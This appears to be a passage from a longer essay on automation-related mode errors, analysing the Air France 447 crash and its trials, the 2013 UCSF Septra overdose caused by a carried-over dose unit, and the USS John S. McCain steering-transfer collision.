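The flight was too long for two pilots, so Air France had assigned a captain and two copilots. Eight minutes before the trouble began, the captain left the cockpit to rest. The copilot in the right seat stood in for him and was also the pilot flying. He had 2,936 flying hours, while the copilot who took the captain's seat as pilot monitoring had 6,547. Under Air France's rules, the captain always called for an emergency manoeuvre by name, whoever was flying. With the captain away, that task apparently fell to his stand-in, who would also be busy flying by hand if the autopilot failed. Airbus instead divided the work between the pilot flying and the pilot monitoring. The regulations required no special training for two copilots working without a captain.

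An airliner calculates its speed by comparing the pressure of the surrounding air with the higher pressure in a forward-facing tube called a Pitot probe. The A330 has three probes, which normally supply the left display, the right display and the standby instrument. Heaters keep them free of ice, but in some high clouds ice crystals can collect in a probe faster than the heater can melt them. The indicated speed then drops, usually for a minute or two. The regulatory icing standard covered supercooled water droplets at up to 30,000 feet, which is below the A330's cruising altitude.

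The flight-control computers also use these speeds. On an A330, they translate the pilot's sidestick movements into movements of the wing and tail surfaces according to a set of rules called a control law. In normal law, the computers limit the angle of attack, so the aircraft cannot stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. When the measured speeds disagree too much, the computers change to alternate law. The stick still raises and lowers the nose in much the same way, but the limit is gone and only a stall warning remains. The control law is therefore a mode that determines whether a long pull on the stick can stall the aircraft.

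### The first 46 seconds

At 02:10:05 UTC, the autopilot disconnected with a loud alarm. The autothrust disconnected within seconds, and the flight controls changed to alternate law. The speed on the left display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The BEA considered it likely that ice crystals had blocked the probes, and was more certain of the result, a temporary disagreement between the three speed readings.

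The pilot flying said "I have the controls". A gust had tipped the aircraft to the right, and he corrected the roll with large stick movements while also pulling the nose up. In about ten seconds he raised it from about 2.5 degrees, which is normal in cruise, to 11 degrees. When the BEA simulated the same seconds without his inputs, the aircraft rolled gradually but its pitch and altitude hardly changed, so his inputs caused the climb. Nobody knows why he pulled. Blocked probes also make the main altimeters read about 300 feet low, and he may have been trying to recover height he thought he had lost. That would explain a small correction, but the aircraft went on to climb 3,000 feet.

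In the same seconds, a synthetic voice twice called out a stall warning, each time for less than a second. The warnings were correct, because an A330 in thin air at cruising speed flies only about 1.5 degrees below the angle of attack that triggers them, and the pull on the stick had used up that margin. The BEA calculated that the warning should have lasted several seconds and then sounded again. It probably cut out because ice in all three probes lowered the measured speed, and the system tolerates a larger angle at low measured speeds. The crew heard the warnings just as the autopilot alarm sounded and the aircraft rolled, and warnings that short are easy to dismiss as another fault.

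Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the pilot monitoring said "we've lost the speeds", and then "alternate law protections". Both were accurate. He then read out messages from ECAM, the central Airbus fault display, in what the BEA called a disorganised manner. He also saw that they were climbing and asked his colleague several times to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose a little each time, which slowed the climb but did not stop it.

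The left-hand speed reading came back after 29 seconds at 223 knots, about 50 knots lower than at the start of the climb. By 2 h 10 min 49, the aircraft was too slow and too high but still flying, with its nose only a little above 6 degrees, its roll under control and its angle of attack below 5 degrees.

### The stall

The stall warning returned two seconds later and was now continuous. The pilot flying pushed the thrust levers fully forward and pulled the nose up again. A vibration began that the BEA thought might be buffet, the shaking that begins as the airflow starts to separate from the wing. The aircraft rose to about 38,000 feet, where its speed was near 185 knots and its angle of attack was 16 degrees, and then began to fall. Over about a minute, the horizontal part of the tail moved to 13 degrees nose-up and stayed there until impact.

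At 2 h 11 min 37, the pilot monitoring took control, and the pilot flying took it back almost at once without saying so. The captain entered the cockpit five seconds later. The aircraft was at about 35,000 feet, falling at 10,000 feet per minute with its engines near full power and its nose still up. The air was meeting the wing at more than 40 degrees.

The stall warning stopped almost as soon as the captain arrived. It had sounded for 54 seconds, and the aircraft was still fully stalled. The A330's warning system ignores the angle-of-attack sensors when all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, because the sensors need enough airflow to give a valid reading and would otherwise set off false alarms. In this stall the measured speeds fell below that limit. When the pilot flying pushed the nose down about half a minute later, the angle of attack decreased, the speeds became valid and the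 warning began again. It restarted ten times before the crash. Reducing the stall could therefore bring the alarm back, and worsening it could silence the alarm. The captain had missed nearly all of the continuous warning but was present for the intermittent one.

At 2 h 12 min 02, the pilot flying said, "I have no more displays", and the other copilot answered that they had no valid indications. The thrust levers were by then at idle, which would make sense if the pilot flying thought the aircraft was going too fast. The BEA noted that pilots learn to regard excessive speed as a grave danger. At a safety conference in December 2008, Airbus had warned airlines that crews could confuse the shaking of a stall with that of excessive speed, but it did not mention that its fly-by-wire aircraft do not shake at high speed. The pilot flying could plausibly have believed the aircraft was going too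 fast, though the lever position is weak evidence that he did.

The ground proximity alarm started 11 seconds before the recordings ended. The last recorded values were a pitch of 16 degrees nose-up and a descent rate of 10,900 feet per minute. According to the BEA, the crew never identified the stall.

### Flight director bars that pointed up

The flight director bars disappeared shortly after the autopilot disconnected, because the computers need two speed sources that agree to calculate them. The flight director buttons stayed lit. Once two sources had agreed for about a second, the bars came back by themselves, but in a different mode. Before the fault, the target had been the cruising altitude. Soon after the bars returned, it was whatever rate of climb the aircraft had when the new mode engaged.

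| Time after 2 h 10 min 00 | Bars | Vertical target |
|---|---|---|
| Until 8 s | Shown | Cruising altitude |
| 8–17 s | Absent | |
| 17–21 s | Shown | Return to cruising altitude |
| 21–26 s | Absent | |
| 26–36 s | Shown | Climb at 6,000 feet per minute |
| 36–42 s | Absent | |
| 42–43 s | Shown | Climb at 1,400 feet per minute |
| 43–47 s | Absent | |
| 47–100 s | Shown | Climb at 1,400 feet per minute |

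While the pilot monitoring was asking for a descent, the bars on the display were set for a steep climb. The target of 1,400 feet per minute was in place four seconds before the continuous stall warning began and remained for nearly all of the warning. Once the aircraft started to fall, only a higher nose could have met that target, so the bars indicated nose-up for roughly the next half-minute. The pilot flying was pulling the nose up throughout that time.

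It is uncertain whether he was following the bars, since no recorder shows where a pilot looks. He had reason to, because Air France instructed pilots in its manual to follow the bars whenever they were in use and to switch them off if they chose not to. The BEA's account of what the pilots said includes the lost speeds, the lost autothrust and the alternate law, but no remark about a new flight director mode, so he probably did not take in that the mode had changed. The annunciation would have appeared in its usual place at the top of the display while he was fighting the roll, and it had come and gone several times in less than a minute.

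The pilot monitoring called out the change to alternate law. If the pilot flying kept pulling back because he believed the computers would still prevent a stall, he made a mode error in the strict sense. He never said what he believed, but according to the Airbus training manual, the computers' protections meant that pilots did not need training in recovering from unusual attitudes.

### The procedure nobody called for

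The Airbus procedure is titled "Unreliable airspeed indication / ADR check". The ADRs are the units that calculate speed and altitude. The procedure begins when the crew notices that the airspeed readings disagree. If this endangers the flight, the pilots first carry out memory items to hold the aircraft steady while they look up more precise settings. To find out whether other crews had followed the procedure, the BEA checked whether they had switched off the flight directors, disconnected the autothrust and set the thrust by hand, and held the nose at 5 degrees. If the crew of flight 447 had done this in the first half-minute of the emergency, the misleading flight director bars would have disappeared and the nose would have stayed well below the 11 degrees it reached.

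Air France had split the procedure into an emergency manoeuvre done from memory, called "IAS douteuse" (doubtful airspeed), for when the fault put the flight in danger, and a longer checklist for when the flight was stable. A crew that judged the flight safe and went directly to the checklist would find no reminder there to switch off the automatic systems. In September 2008, Airbus had advised Air France that the memory items were only for situations that compromised safety, which in its view did not include cruise. A crew that remembered all of this correctly could therefore have left the flight directors on in cruise.

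The BEA's list of causes included the crew's failure to connect the loss of airspeed with the procedure. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* also highlighted the finding that neither copilot had called for it. The pilot monitoring had recognised the fault eleven seconds into the emergency, but nothing prompted him to turn to the procedure. ECAM names the problem and lists the actions to take for most failures on an A330, though not for this one. Its screen, which had room for seven lines, showed effects such as the loss of the autopilot and autothrust, but no message that the airspeed was unreliable.

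The procedure's title may also have discouraged crews from using it. The BEA compared crews' accounts of seventeen similar events and found that they had rarely used the procedure. Some said that so many warnings had made it hard to choose a procedure. Others were certain that their speeds were wrong, so a procedure for doubtful speeds did not seem to apply. The pilot monitoring on flight 447 did not sound doubtful about the speeds either.

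### How other crews got through the same fault

Thirteen of the earlier events, on A330s and A340s of five airlines, left enough data for detailed study. The autopilot disconnected by itself in all of them. The flight directors disappeared and came back in nearly all, and there was no sign that any crew had switched them off. Nine crews got a stall warning. As far as the BEA could tell, none of the thirteen crews carried out the memory items or the longer procedure, and four did not recognise the fault as unreliable airspeed.

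All thirteen flights remained under control. Their crews concentrated on flying, and either held the nose at its cruise angle or descended. Five crews descended on purpose after a stall warning, one by 3,500 feet. Apart from these descents, the planes' altitude varied by no more than about 1,000 feet.

The crew of another A330, flown by the Brazilian airline TAM in 2003, came closer to what happened on flight 447. Both pilots pulled the nose up when the autopilot disconnected, one of them with the stick fully back, and the nose reached 13 degrees. The stall warning sounded several times. Each time they pushed the nose down hard, and the aircraft stayed within 600 feet of its altitude.

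These incidents give no failure rate, because the study included only flights that ended well and left good data. But they weaken the idea that the procedure was what kept this fault from causing an accident. The crews managed without it because an A330 in cruise stays nearly level if the pilots leave pitch and thrust alone. The procedure would still have made them safer, since two crews re-engaged an autopilot when two airspeed readings agreed but were both wrong, a mistake it would have prevented.

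### Training for a surprise that everyone expected

Air France had included the doubtful-airspeed exercise in its 2008–2009 simulator programme, and the pilot flying did it in February 2009, four months before the accident. The exercise took place just after takeoff, in normal law and without any alarm. Air France and Airbus considered takeoff the most critical case because the ground is near and the crew is changing the aircraft's configuration. That choice is defensible, but the pilots received a booklet describing the theme beforehand, so the exercise taught them to carry out the manoeuvre after they knew what had failed. The crew over the Atlantic had trouble earlier, in identifying the failure. The booklet also stated that ECAM would display a failure of this kind except in exceptional circumstances.

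Startle, the reflex jolt caused by a sudden event, can disrupt thinking and lead to rough use of the controls for some seconds. At its December 2008 conference, Airbus told airlines that crews needed to contain the "startle factor" and move the controls in measured amounts. Pilots can hardly practise that in an exercise they have read about in advance.

According to the human factors group that the BEA set up for the investigation, memory items work only if pilots have rehearsed them so often that noticing the anomaly is enough to trigger them, without first having to understand the problem, and if no other signal suggests a different action. The one A330 session each of these pilots had was far too little rehearsal. On flight 447, the flight director bars also reappeared and suggested a different action.

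The pilots had practised stalls even less, and only at low altitude, in initial training and in their courses on the smaller A320 some years earlier. Their A330 conversion and recurrent training did not cover stalls. The drill at the time was to reduce the angle of attack and apply full thrust together, and to expect to lose very little height. The pilot flying applied full thrust, but an A330 has hardly any to spare at 38,000 feet, and ending a stall there requires lowering the nose and losing a good deal of height. A simulator could not have shown the pilots how the aircraft would behave after it stalled, because simulators rely on flight-test data and no one had tested an A330 in that state.

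The BEA made 41 recommendations to regulators in several countries, on subjects ranging from cockpit design and training to search and rescue. According to the magazine Flying's summary of those that bear on the crew's behaviour, the investigators wanted better simulators and more realistic exercises, better information on the flight instruments, and a review of how the stall warning works at very low speeds.

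### What Airbus and Air France knew

Between May 2008 and March 2009, Air France crews reported losing airspeed readings in cruise nine times, and seven of the reports mentioned a stall warning. The airline's safety staff interviewed most of the pilots and concluded in autumn 2008 that there was no immediate danger. After the accident, Air France searched its flight data and found six more cases that crews had not reported as lost airspeed readings.

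In November 2008 the airline sent its A330 and A340 pilots a note on the incidents. It described the symptoms and gave four general recommendations, but it did not repeat the procedure or the conditions for using it. It also mentioned that the crews had felt no sign of an approaching stall although the warning had sounded. A 2004 Airbus bulletin listed an "undue stall warning" among the possible symptoms of false airspeed, but the booklet for the simulator exercise listed the stall warning among the things a crew could rely on. A pilot who had read all three could reasonably have expected a stall warning in this situation and taken it for a false one. It is unknown whether the pilots of flight 447 did so.

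Airbus had recommended a newer model of probe in 2007, but told Air France in 2008 that the new model was unlikely to help against ice crystals. Airbus revised its view in April 2009 after tests by Thales, the manufacturer, and Air France decided to replace the probes on its whole long-haul Airbus fleet. The first batch arrived six days before the accident, and the aircraft that crashed still had the old ones. According to AVweb, Europe's aviation safety agency had recognised how serious probe icing could be but had not made the change mandatory.

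### The French trials

A French criminal investigation ran alongside the safety investigation and lasted much longer. Investigating magistrates dismissed the case in 2019, but Airbus and Air France went on trial for involuntary manslaughter in 2022. In April 2023, the Paris criminal court acquitted both. It found them careless and negligent and held them liable under civil law, but it saw no certain causal link between those faults and the crash, which a criminal conviction required.

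The prosecution appealed, and the Paris Court of Appeal tried the companies again in autumn 2025. On 21 May 2026 it convicted both and fined each 225,000 euros, the maximum. The judges held that the first court had overlooked the chain of causes to which the pilots' actions belonged, the news agency AFP reported in Boursorama's *Crash du Rio-Paris* (2026). They described a build-up of faults by both companies over several years, and found that Airbus had underestimated how serious the probe failures were and had not properly informed the airlines that used the probes. TourMaG's *Crash du vol AF447*, a trade-press article that draws on Le Monde, reports that the court found Air France had not prepared its crews well enough for a stall at high altitude and had not properly passed on what it learned from earlier incidents.

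Both companies announced the same day that they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases. Air France regretted the ruling and pointed out that the courts had twice cleared it of criminal responsibility, according to the Reuters report *France-Condamnées en appel pour le crash Rio-Paris*, carried by Boursorama. Airbus argued that the conviction contradicted the 2019 dismissal and 2023 acquittal, according to Boursorama's *Airbus se pourvoit en cassation après sa condamnation*. The pilots' union SNPL, a civil party to the case, welcomed the conviction, having long maintained that the accident could not be attributed to the pilots alone.

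The judges and the investigators had little to disagree about on the facts of the flight, but they were answering different questions. The BEA, which by law does not assign blame, asked whether another crew in the same situation would have done the same. A probable yes is enough to justify recommending changes to training, procedures or the cockpit. A criminal court has to decide whether a particular company was at fault and whether that fault contributed to the deaths, and a likely explanation may not be enough to prove that.

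The earlier incidents help explain how two courts could reach opposite results. Other crews, some from Air France with the same training, met the same fault and flew on, so it is hard to be certain that better training or a clearer note would have saved flight 447. This is close to the reasoning behind the acquittal. The same incidents also showed the companies, well before June 2009, that crews were not using the procedure and that stall warnings were common. A court that looks at the years before the flight can conclude that the companies had repeated chances to prevent the crash, whatever the pilots then did. The Court of Cassation reviews questions of law and does not rehear the evidence, so it can decide only whether the appeal judges were entitled to reason this way.

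## A 2013 hospital overdose: an order typed in the wrong unit that passed every check

In July 2013, a 16-year-old boy at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) swallowed 38½ antibiotic tablets instead of one. Hours later he had a grand mal seizure, a convulsion of the whole body, and stopped breathing. He survived, after about an extra week in intensive care. Unlike the crew of flight 447, who never started the procedure that fitted their situation, the hospital staff had completed nearly every step required between prescribing a drug and giving it to a patient.

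The fullest account is *The Digital Doctor* (2015) by Robert Wachter, a senior physician at UCSF, who heard about the case at a hospital meeting and interviewed the staff involved. In Lean Blog's *Bob Wachter on The Digital Doctor, Patient Safety, and Lean in Healthcare* (2015), he said that the hospital fired nobody and that it chose to discuss the error openly because other hospitals were seeing similar ones. Wachter was writing about his own employer, but his account is unflattering.

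### One number, two units

The boy had NEMO syndrome, a rare genetic disease that causes frequent infections, and took one tablet of the antibiotic Septra twice a day at home. According to *The Error*, a chapter of Wachter's book, he entered the hospital on the morning of 26 July for a routine colonoscopy to examine a polyp and a narrowed stretch of bowel. A resident (a doctor in specialist training) ordered his Septra through Epic, the hospital's electronic health record.

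Septra combines two drugs, and doctors state the dose in milligrams of only one, trimethoprim. A double-strength tablet contains 160 mg of trimethoprim and 800 mg of sulfamethoxazole, according to Pfizer's label, *SEPTRA*.

Children's weights vary so much that doctors often calculate their doses per kilogram, so the ordering screen accepted two units. In milligrams, the number the doctor typed was the dose. In milligrams per kilogram, the software multiplied that number by the patient's weight. The unit was therefore a mode that changed the meaning of the number. EyeWorld, a magazine for eye surgeons, links the per-kilogram unit to patients under 40 kg. The number of tablets implies that the boy weighed about 38.5 kg, so the order would probably have been in milligrams from the start if he had been 1.5 kg heavier.

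Salber (2015), in *Hope, hype and harm at the dawn of medicine's computer age*, a review of Wachter's book, explains how the order went wrong. With the arithmetic added, the steps were:

1. The resident ordered the drug per kilogram. The hospital's current guide, UCSF's *Pediatric Antimicrobial Dosing at Benioff Children's Hospitals*, gives 5 mg per kilogram for a mild or moderate infection. At 38.5 kg that is 192.5 mg, which is more than one tablet and less than two.
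2. The pharmacist asked her to change the order so that the dose would be 160 mg, or one tablet.
3. She typed 160. The screen had kept the unit from her original order, milligrams per kilogram.
4. The software multiplied 160 mg by 38.5 and arrived at 6,160 mg, or 38½ tablets.

This was a mode error, since the resident thought she was typing milligrams. As at Bangalore and San Francisco, an earlier entry determined the effect of the next one. The unit was part of the order she signed, but she had little reason to check a setting she hadn't touched. The number she typed was right, so anyone who checked only the number would have found nothing wrong, although The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, attributes the overdose to "one wrong number typed into a single field".

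### Five checks

The order then went through five checks before the boy took the tablets.

| Check | What it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alert to the resident | The dose with the recommended range | The alert appeared and she dismissed it |
| Pharmacist's review | The order with his own knowledge, helped by another alert | The alert appeared and he approved the order |
| Dispensing robot | The tablets with the order | They matched |
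| Nurse's judgement | The tablets with her sense of a normal dose | She had doubts but did not call anyone |
| Barcode scan | The tablets with the order | They matched |

Both alerts were correct. The resident had done the required ten hours of computer training and had used the same system at medical school. But alerts bothered her constantly, according to *The Doctor*, another chapter of the book. Even giving a feverish child Tylenol every four hours triggered one. She had dozens of tasks waiting, assumed the Septra alert was also meaningless, and clicked out of it.

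UCSF did not let any order go directly from a doctor to a nurse. *The Pharmacist* describes the pharmacist's job as signing off every medication order for the children's wards. He worked with three other pharmacists in a room that Wachter compares in size to a motorhome, and alerts came up on nearly every order. He had just asked for the right dose, which may have made the error harder to notice, because an order containing the number 160 would have looked like the correction he was waiting for.

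The order went next to a $7 million robot that UCSF had installed in 2010. The robot took the tablets from the shelves, sealed them in barcoded packages and bound them on half a dozen plastic rings, and a van carried them to the ward. Rough Type, technology writer Nicholas Carr's blog, quotes the pharmacist as explaining that the hospital had stopped having a pharmacist check the robot's work because the machine was so accurate. In earlier years, a technician would have counted the tablets out of a jar. Wachter thinks the technician would have stopped about halfway to ask the pharmacist what was going on.

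The nurse had been at UCSF for about ten months, in her first job after nursing school, and was covering a shift on a ward she didn't know. GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016) recounts that the dose seemed large to her. She thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy, and wondered whether the boy was in a research programme. The boy did not object. Salber writes that his mother had told him to expect a lot of pills before the procedure. The nurse also knew that a doctor and a pharmacist had approved the order, and she believed her scanner would settle whether the dose was right. She scanned the first tablet, and the system showed that 38 of the dose's 39 tablets were still to come.

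### Checks that take the order as correct

A barcode scan at the bedside compares the package in the nurse's hand with the order, so it can catch the wrong drug, strength or number of tablets, but not an error in the order itself. If the nurse had tried to give the boy one tablet, the right dose, the scanner would have rejected it as incomplete.

The scan also did some harm. The nurse had a well-founded doubt and used the scanner to resolve it. She took the result as an independent opinion, but it only repeated what the resident had signed. *The Nurse* calls this automation bias, which means relying so heavily on what a computer shows that people discount other evidence, including what they see and hear. The word "bias" is a little unfair to her, because the scanner worked reliably and she misunderstood what it did, much as the Asiana crew misunderstood what the autothrottle did in HOLD.

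Research on dispensing machines can have the same blind spot. *Effect of automated drug distribution systems on medication error rates* found that robots and automated cabinets in a geriatric unit cut the discrepancies between what physicians ordered and what nurses gave by more than half. That reduction matters because wrong deliveries harm patients too. But this measure would not count UCSF's Septra overdose as an error, because the nurse gave what the physician had ordered.

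Dose alerts make a better comparison because the recommended range comes from outside the order, but they still depend on other entries in the record. In *Weighty Mistake*, a case published by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, a triage nurse entered a child's weight of 25 pounds as 25 kilograms, more than double the actual weight. The child received four doses that were too large before anyone corrected the prescription. An alert that used the recorded weight would not have flagged those doses. Software can only catch such an error by comparing the weight with something else, such as the child's age.

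### How often clinicians override alerts

Hospital clinicians routinely dismissed alerts. In several studies of electronic ordering, they accepted only 4 to 11% of the advice in alerts. The number of alerts helps explain this. When researchers silently turned on all of a vendor's default dose alerts for three months, the alerts fired on 104,098 of 834,911 orders, about 12%. Wachter told WHYY's *Diagnosing digital difficulties in medicine* that physicians got 30,000 to 40,000 alerts a month, apparently meaning his whole hospital, and that the monitors in its intensive care units produced 2.5 million.

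Many alerts are irrelevant, and doctors are right to override those, so a low acceptance rate does not show how often doctors make mistakes. The harm comes when clinicians have seen so many useless alerts that they respond less to later ones.

Kirkendall, Kouril and colleagues looked for large overdoses in the orders that a children's hospital recorded between June 2011 and May 2013, ending two months before the UCSF case. Their starting point was that prescribers often order doses outside the recommended range and tend to ignore the resulting alerts. They argued that the design of the system causes some of these errors, so a hospital can find design faults by studying its largest overdoses. Such a search might find a fault like a unit field that carries over from one entry to the next before a patient is hurt.

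Physicians still report similar problems. *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use*, a survey of Swiss physicians published in January 2026, grouped 97 reports under ordering, alerts and verification. One physician described a mix-up between milligrams and millilitres of an opioid, and another described a system that accepted dangerously high doses for newborns. The physicians complained about missing alerts and about too many alerts.

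Some hospitals have cut the number of alerts. Children's Hospital Association's *How One Hospital Reduced EMR Alerts by 52%* (2026) reports that staff at one children's hospital reduced the time they spent on alerts from 143 hours a month to 65. One alert the hospital cut back warned that a patient was getting worse. Clinicians were already noticing this before the system did, and the hospital found no sign that they responded any later once the alert was cut back. These are one hospital's figures about its own project. They show that it could remove many alerts without obvious harm, but not that doctors now read the remaining ones.

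### Remedies in software and in procedure

According to *The downsides of automating health care* (2015), by the surgeon who blogs as Skeptical Scalpel, the hospital's root cause analysis found an ordering program that was too complex, a nurse on an unfamiliar ward, a busy pharmacy prone to distraction, alert fatigue, and a culture that may have discouraged staff from questioning authority or the computer. Only the first is purely a software problem. Alert fatigue comes from both the software and the way people work with it, and the rest are matters of staffing, procedure and culture.

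UCSF later drew up a plan to reduce medication harm in its children's hospitals, with a goal of 10% fewer harmful events in the 2024 financial year. The plan covers much more than this kind of error. It has a software side and a procedural side:

- **Software:** support within the electronic record for doctors who prescribe high-risk medicines, and better drug libraries for smart pumps, which are infusion pumps with built-in dose limits.
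- **Procedure:** teaching for prescribers, and getting staff to use the pump libraries consistently.

Training would have done little to prevent the error in the Septra order. The resident and the pharmacist both knew the right dose, and the resident already knew the software. Changing the ordering screen would have helped more, though some designs address this kind of error better than others.

The most direct fix is to change the default. AHRQ's *Finding Fault With the Default Alert* describes a resident who prescribed far too much phenytoin, a drug for seizures, because the software defaulted to three doses a day. The resident overrode an alert, and the pharmacy filled the prescription without questioning it. Afterwards the hospital changed the default to once a day. The equivalent on the Septra screen would be to clear the unit whenever a doctor edits an order, so that she has to choose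 it again.

Another design makes the doctor work harder to get past an alert. *Using a computerized provider order entry system* describes dosing software for children that required anyone who entered a dose outside the permitted range to type the same value again. The software's designers preferred this to asking for a reason, and an account in EyeWorld suggests they were right. It came from a prescriber who always typed "Benefit outweighs risk" when a certain message demanded a justification. Retyping is good at catching a mistyped digit, but the resident would have typed 160 again, because 160 was what she meant. To notice the error, she would have needed to type the total, 6,160 mg, or the number of tablets.

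A hard stop, an alert that blocks an order until the prescriber deals with it, would probably have prevented the overdose. *Computerized dose range checking using hard and soft stop alerts* (2017) followed the introduction of these alerts in paediatric intensive care. Prescribers cancelled 64% of the orders that set off a hard alert, reduced the dose in 28.7% and submitted 7.4% as written. A cancelled order can be re-entered in another form, so these figures don't measure how many dangerous doses the alerts stopped. Still, prescribers rarely dismissed the alerts out of habit. The limit for Septra would be easy to set. UCSF's current guide caps an oral dose at 320 mg even for a severe infection, and the boy's order was 19 times that. Hospitals would have to reserve hard stops for extreme doses, since wards couldn't function if 12% of all orders were blocked.

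Wachter wanted software companies to test their products on clinicians much more. In UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015), he contrasted them with Boeing, whose engineers had sat behind pilots for thousands of hours while designing the 777 cockpit. Such testing might well have exposed the problem with the unit field, but it doesn't prevent every misreading. The crew of Asiana 214, a 777, misread the autothrottle twenty days before the boy was admitted.

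### Could a questioning nurse or pharmacist have stopped it?

Many people who read about the case concluded that somebody should have refused the order. Skeptical Scalpel wrote that a pharmacist counting tablets twenty years earlier would probably have questioned it, and that most nurses of that era would have balked at it. In *The Evolution of Technology & Human Interaction*, DiTrapano, a pharmacist, cites a colleague who trains new pharmacists to assume that every order is wrong until they can prove otherwise.

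The case for blaming the nurse is strong on the facts. One phone call from her would have been enough to prevent the overdose, and 39 tablets was a clear warning. Wachter has argued that hospitals should hold staff accountable when they ignore reasonable safety rules, such as cleaning their hands. But he treats the overdose as a different kind of failure, and the nurse's behaviour supports him. She did question the dose, but the approvals already on the order made it seem more likely that she was wrong, and the tool the hospital had given her for checking doses confirmed the order.

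DiTrapano's rule is also hard to follow for people who process orders all day. Nearly all the orders they see are correct, and Bainbridge had pointed out decades earlier how quickly attention fades when nothing is wrong. A technician counting tablets from a jar would have noticed a huge dose without being suspicious, because it would have taken much longer to count. When UCSF replaced the jar with the robot, it lost this check, which nobody had designed and no procedure mentioned.

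A hospital could restore that check with a written rule, for example that nurses must phone the pharmacist before giving more than ten tablets of one medicine at a time. Like an airline's rule for going around, it would depend on something the nurse can see, so she would not need to work out what had gone wrong or feel confident enough to challenge a doctor. The rule would not catch an overdose that fits into one tablet or one syringe, so hospitals still need the dose limit in the software.

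## USS John S. McCain: a crew that thought it had lost steering

Shortly before 05:24 on 21 August 2017, the US Navy destroyer USS John S. McCain turned left across the path of a slower tanker, Alnic MC, in the Singapore Strait. The tanker's bow tore a hole 28 feet wide in the destroyer's left side. Ten sailors died in a sleeping compartment that flooded in under a minute, and 48 others were injured.

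About three minutes earlier the helmsman, the sailor at the wheel, had reported that he had lost steering. The steering still worked, but someone had moved control of it to the console beside his, so his wheel had stopped working. Nobody on the bridge realised that control had moved. The main independent account is the NTSB's report MAR-19/01, *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* (2019), parts of which the Navy redacted. The US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports* (2017) has a timeline that gives the steering transfers and engine orders to the second.

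### A bridge run from touchscreens

In 2016 the McCain received the Integrated Bridge and Navigation System (IBNS), made by Northrop Grumman. It put the steering and engine controls on touchscreens and combined the radar picture with digital charts. Miller, Rose and colleagues, who reconstructed the accident for the news organisation ProPublica in December 2019, found that the Navy wanted the system partly because it needed fewer people. Three sailors could run a bridge that had sometimes held a dozen or more.

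The crew could steer from several stations, but only one at a time. One sailor normally controlled both steering and speed from the helm on the bridge. The lee helm next to it could take over either task. Other stations were elsewhere on the bridge, and an emergency station called aft steering was at the back of the ship.

In the computer-assisted steering modes, transferring control between stations took two people, because a sailor at each station had to press a button. In backup manual mode, the software kept offering control to all the other stations, and a sailor at any of them could accept it alone. The designers allowed this so that if an attack destroyed the bridge, sailors elsewhere in the ship could take over without waiting for approval.

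The Navy's written guidance named computer-assisted manual as the normal mode. But the McCain usually ran in backup manual, and so did other ships with the same system, according to Soule's blog post *HRO 9k Collision at Sea*, which summarises the two official reports. The captain told the NTSB that he thought backup manual gave a more direct link between the console and the steering, and that other captains preferred it too.

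He also had little faith in the system. It had produced alerts on 63 occasions that August, most of them about the steering and most quickly cleared, and technicians were waiting in Singapore to examine it. At about 04:36 on the day of the collision, after another false alarm, he ordered the steering into backup manual. "I'm a dinosaur, maybe," he later told investigators. Choosing the simpler-sounding mode in crowded water was an understandable response to an unreliable display, but it removed the requirement for a second person. Miller and colleagues found that neither he nor the Navy had clearly understood that danger.

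### An order to move the throttles

By 05:18 the McCain was making about 20 knots along one of the busiest shipping lanes in the world, passing slower ships as close as 600 yards away. The helmsman was holding between one and four degrees of right rudder to stay on course against the current. He had joined the Navy six months earlier, had steered the ship on his own only six times, and had taken the wheel so that another sailor could get a meal.

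At about 05:19 the captain saw that the helmsman was struggling to steer and adjust the speed at the same time. He ordered the watch to split the work, leaving the steering with the helmsman and giving the throttles to the sailor at the lee helm. The crew had not discussed this at the previous day's briefing, and the helmsman could remember doing it only once or twice.

The boatswain's mate of the watch, who supervised both sailors, leaned over the helmsman's screen to transfer the throttles through a drop-down menu, one propeller shaft at a time. He and the lee helmsman were on loan from the cruiser USS Antietam, which did not have the IBNS. At 05:20:39, steering control moved to the lee helm, and control of the port shaft followed eight seconds later.

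Nobody has established who transferred steering control to the lee helm. All three sailors denied touching a control that could have done it. The NTSB thought that someone at the lee helm had probably taken control without the helmsman's involvement, which only backup manual mode allowed. Both the NTSB and the Navy ruled out a malfunction. They relied partly on the system's own logs, which would be weak evidence alone, but the Navy also inspected and tested the components and found no fault that contributed.

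According to the NTSB report, as quoted in the trade magazine Professional Mariner, the steering mode changed from backup manual to computer-assisted manual in the same second that control changed stations. Nobody had ordered either change, and the mode change affected how the crew handled the emergency.

The transfer set the rudders to zero. Without the few degrees of right rudder that had kept it straight, the ship began to drift left. The helmsman turned his wheel slightly one way and then the other, saw no response, and called out a loss of steering, as his training required. Both his screen and the lee helmsman's showed which station had control, in a small box of green text slightly larger than the type in an ordinary document. As on the Turkish and Asiana flights, the indication was accurate. But the helmsman had not given the steering to anyone, so he had no reason to check who had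 it, and the lee helmsman thought he had taken over only the throttles.

### Two shafts at different speeds

The McCain has two propeller shafts, and it turns if one drives harder than the other. A sailor could "gang" the two throttles on the touchscreen so that a change to one also changed the other. They had been ganged at the helm but became unganged during the transfer. The lee helmsman remembered ticking the box to gang them again, but the Navy and the NTSB both concluded from the data that they stayed unganged.

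At 05:22:05 the captain, trying to limit the danger, ordered the ship to slow to 10 knots. The lee helmsman lowered one throttle, and only the port shaft slowed. The starboard shaft went on driving at the setting for 20 knots and pushed the ship round to the left. The Navy's timeline gives this sequence:

| Time | Station steering | Heading (degrees) | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 05:20:39 | Lee helm | 230 (ordered) | Steering moves from the helm and the rudders centre |
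| 05:21:00 | Lee helm | 229 | Helmsman reports loss of steering; tanker 582 yards away, ahead and to the left |
| 05:22:07 | Lee helm | 216 | Port shaft slows, starboard shaft does not |
| 05:23:01 | Aft steering | 194 | Aft steering takes control |
| 05:23:16 | Helm | | Control returns to the helm |
| 05:23:24 | Helm | 183 | Lee helmsman matches the throttles |
| 05:23:27 | Aft steering | | Aft steering takes control again |
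| 05:23:44 | Aft steering | 177 | Right rudder has almost stopped the turn |
| 05:23:58 | Aft steering | | Collision |

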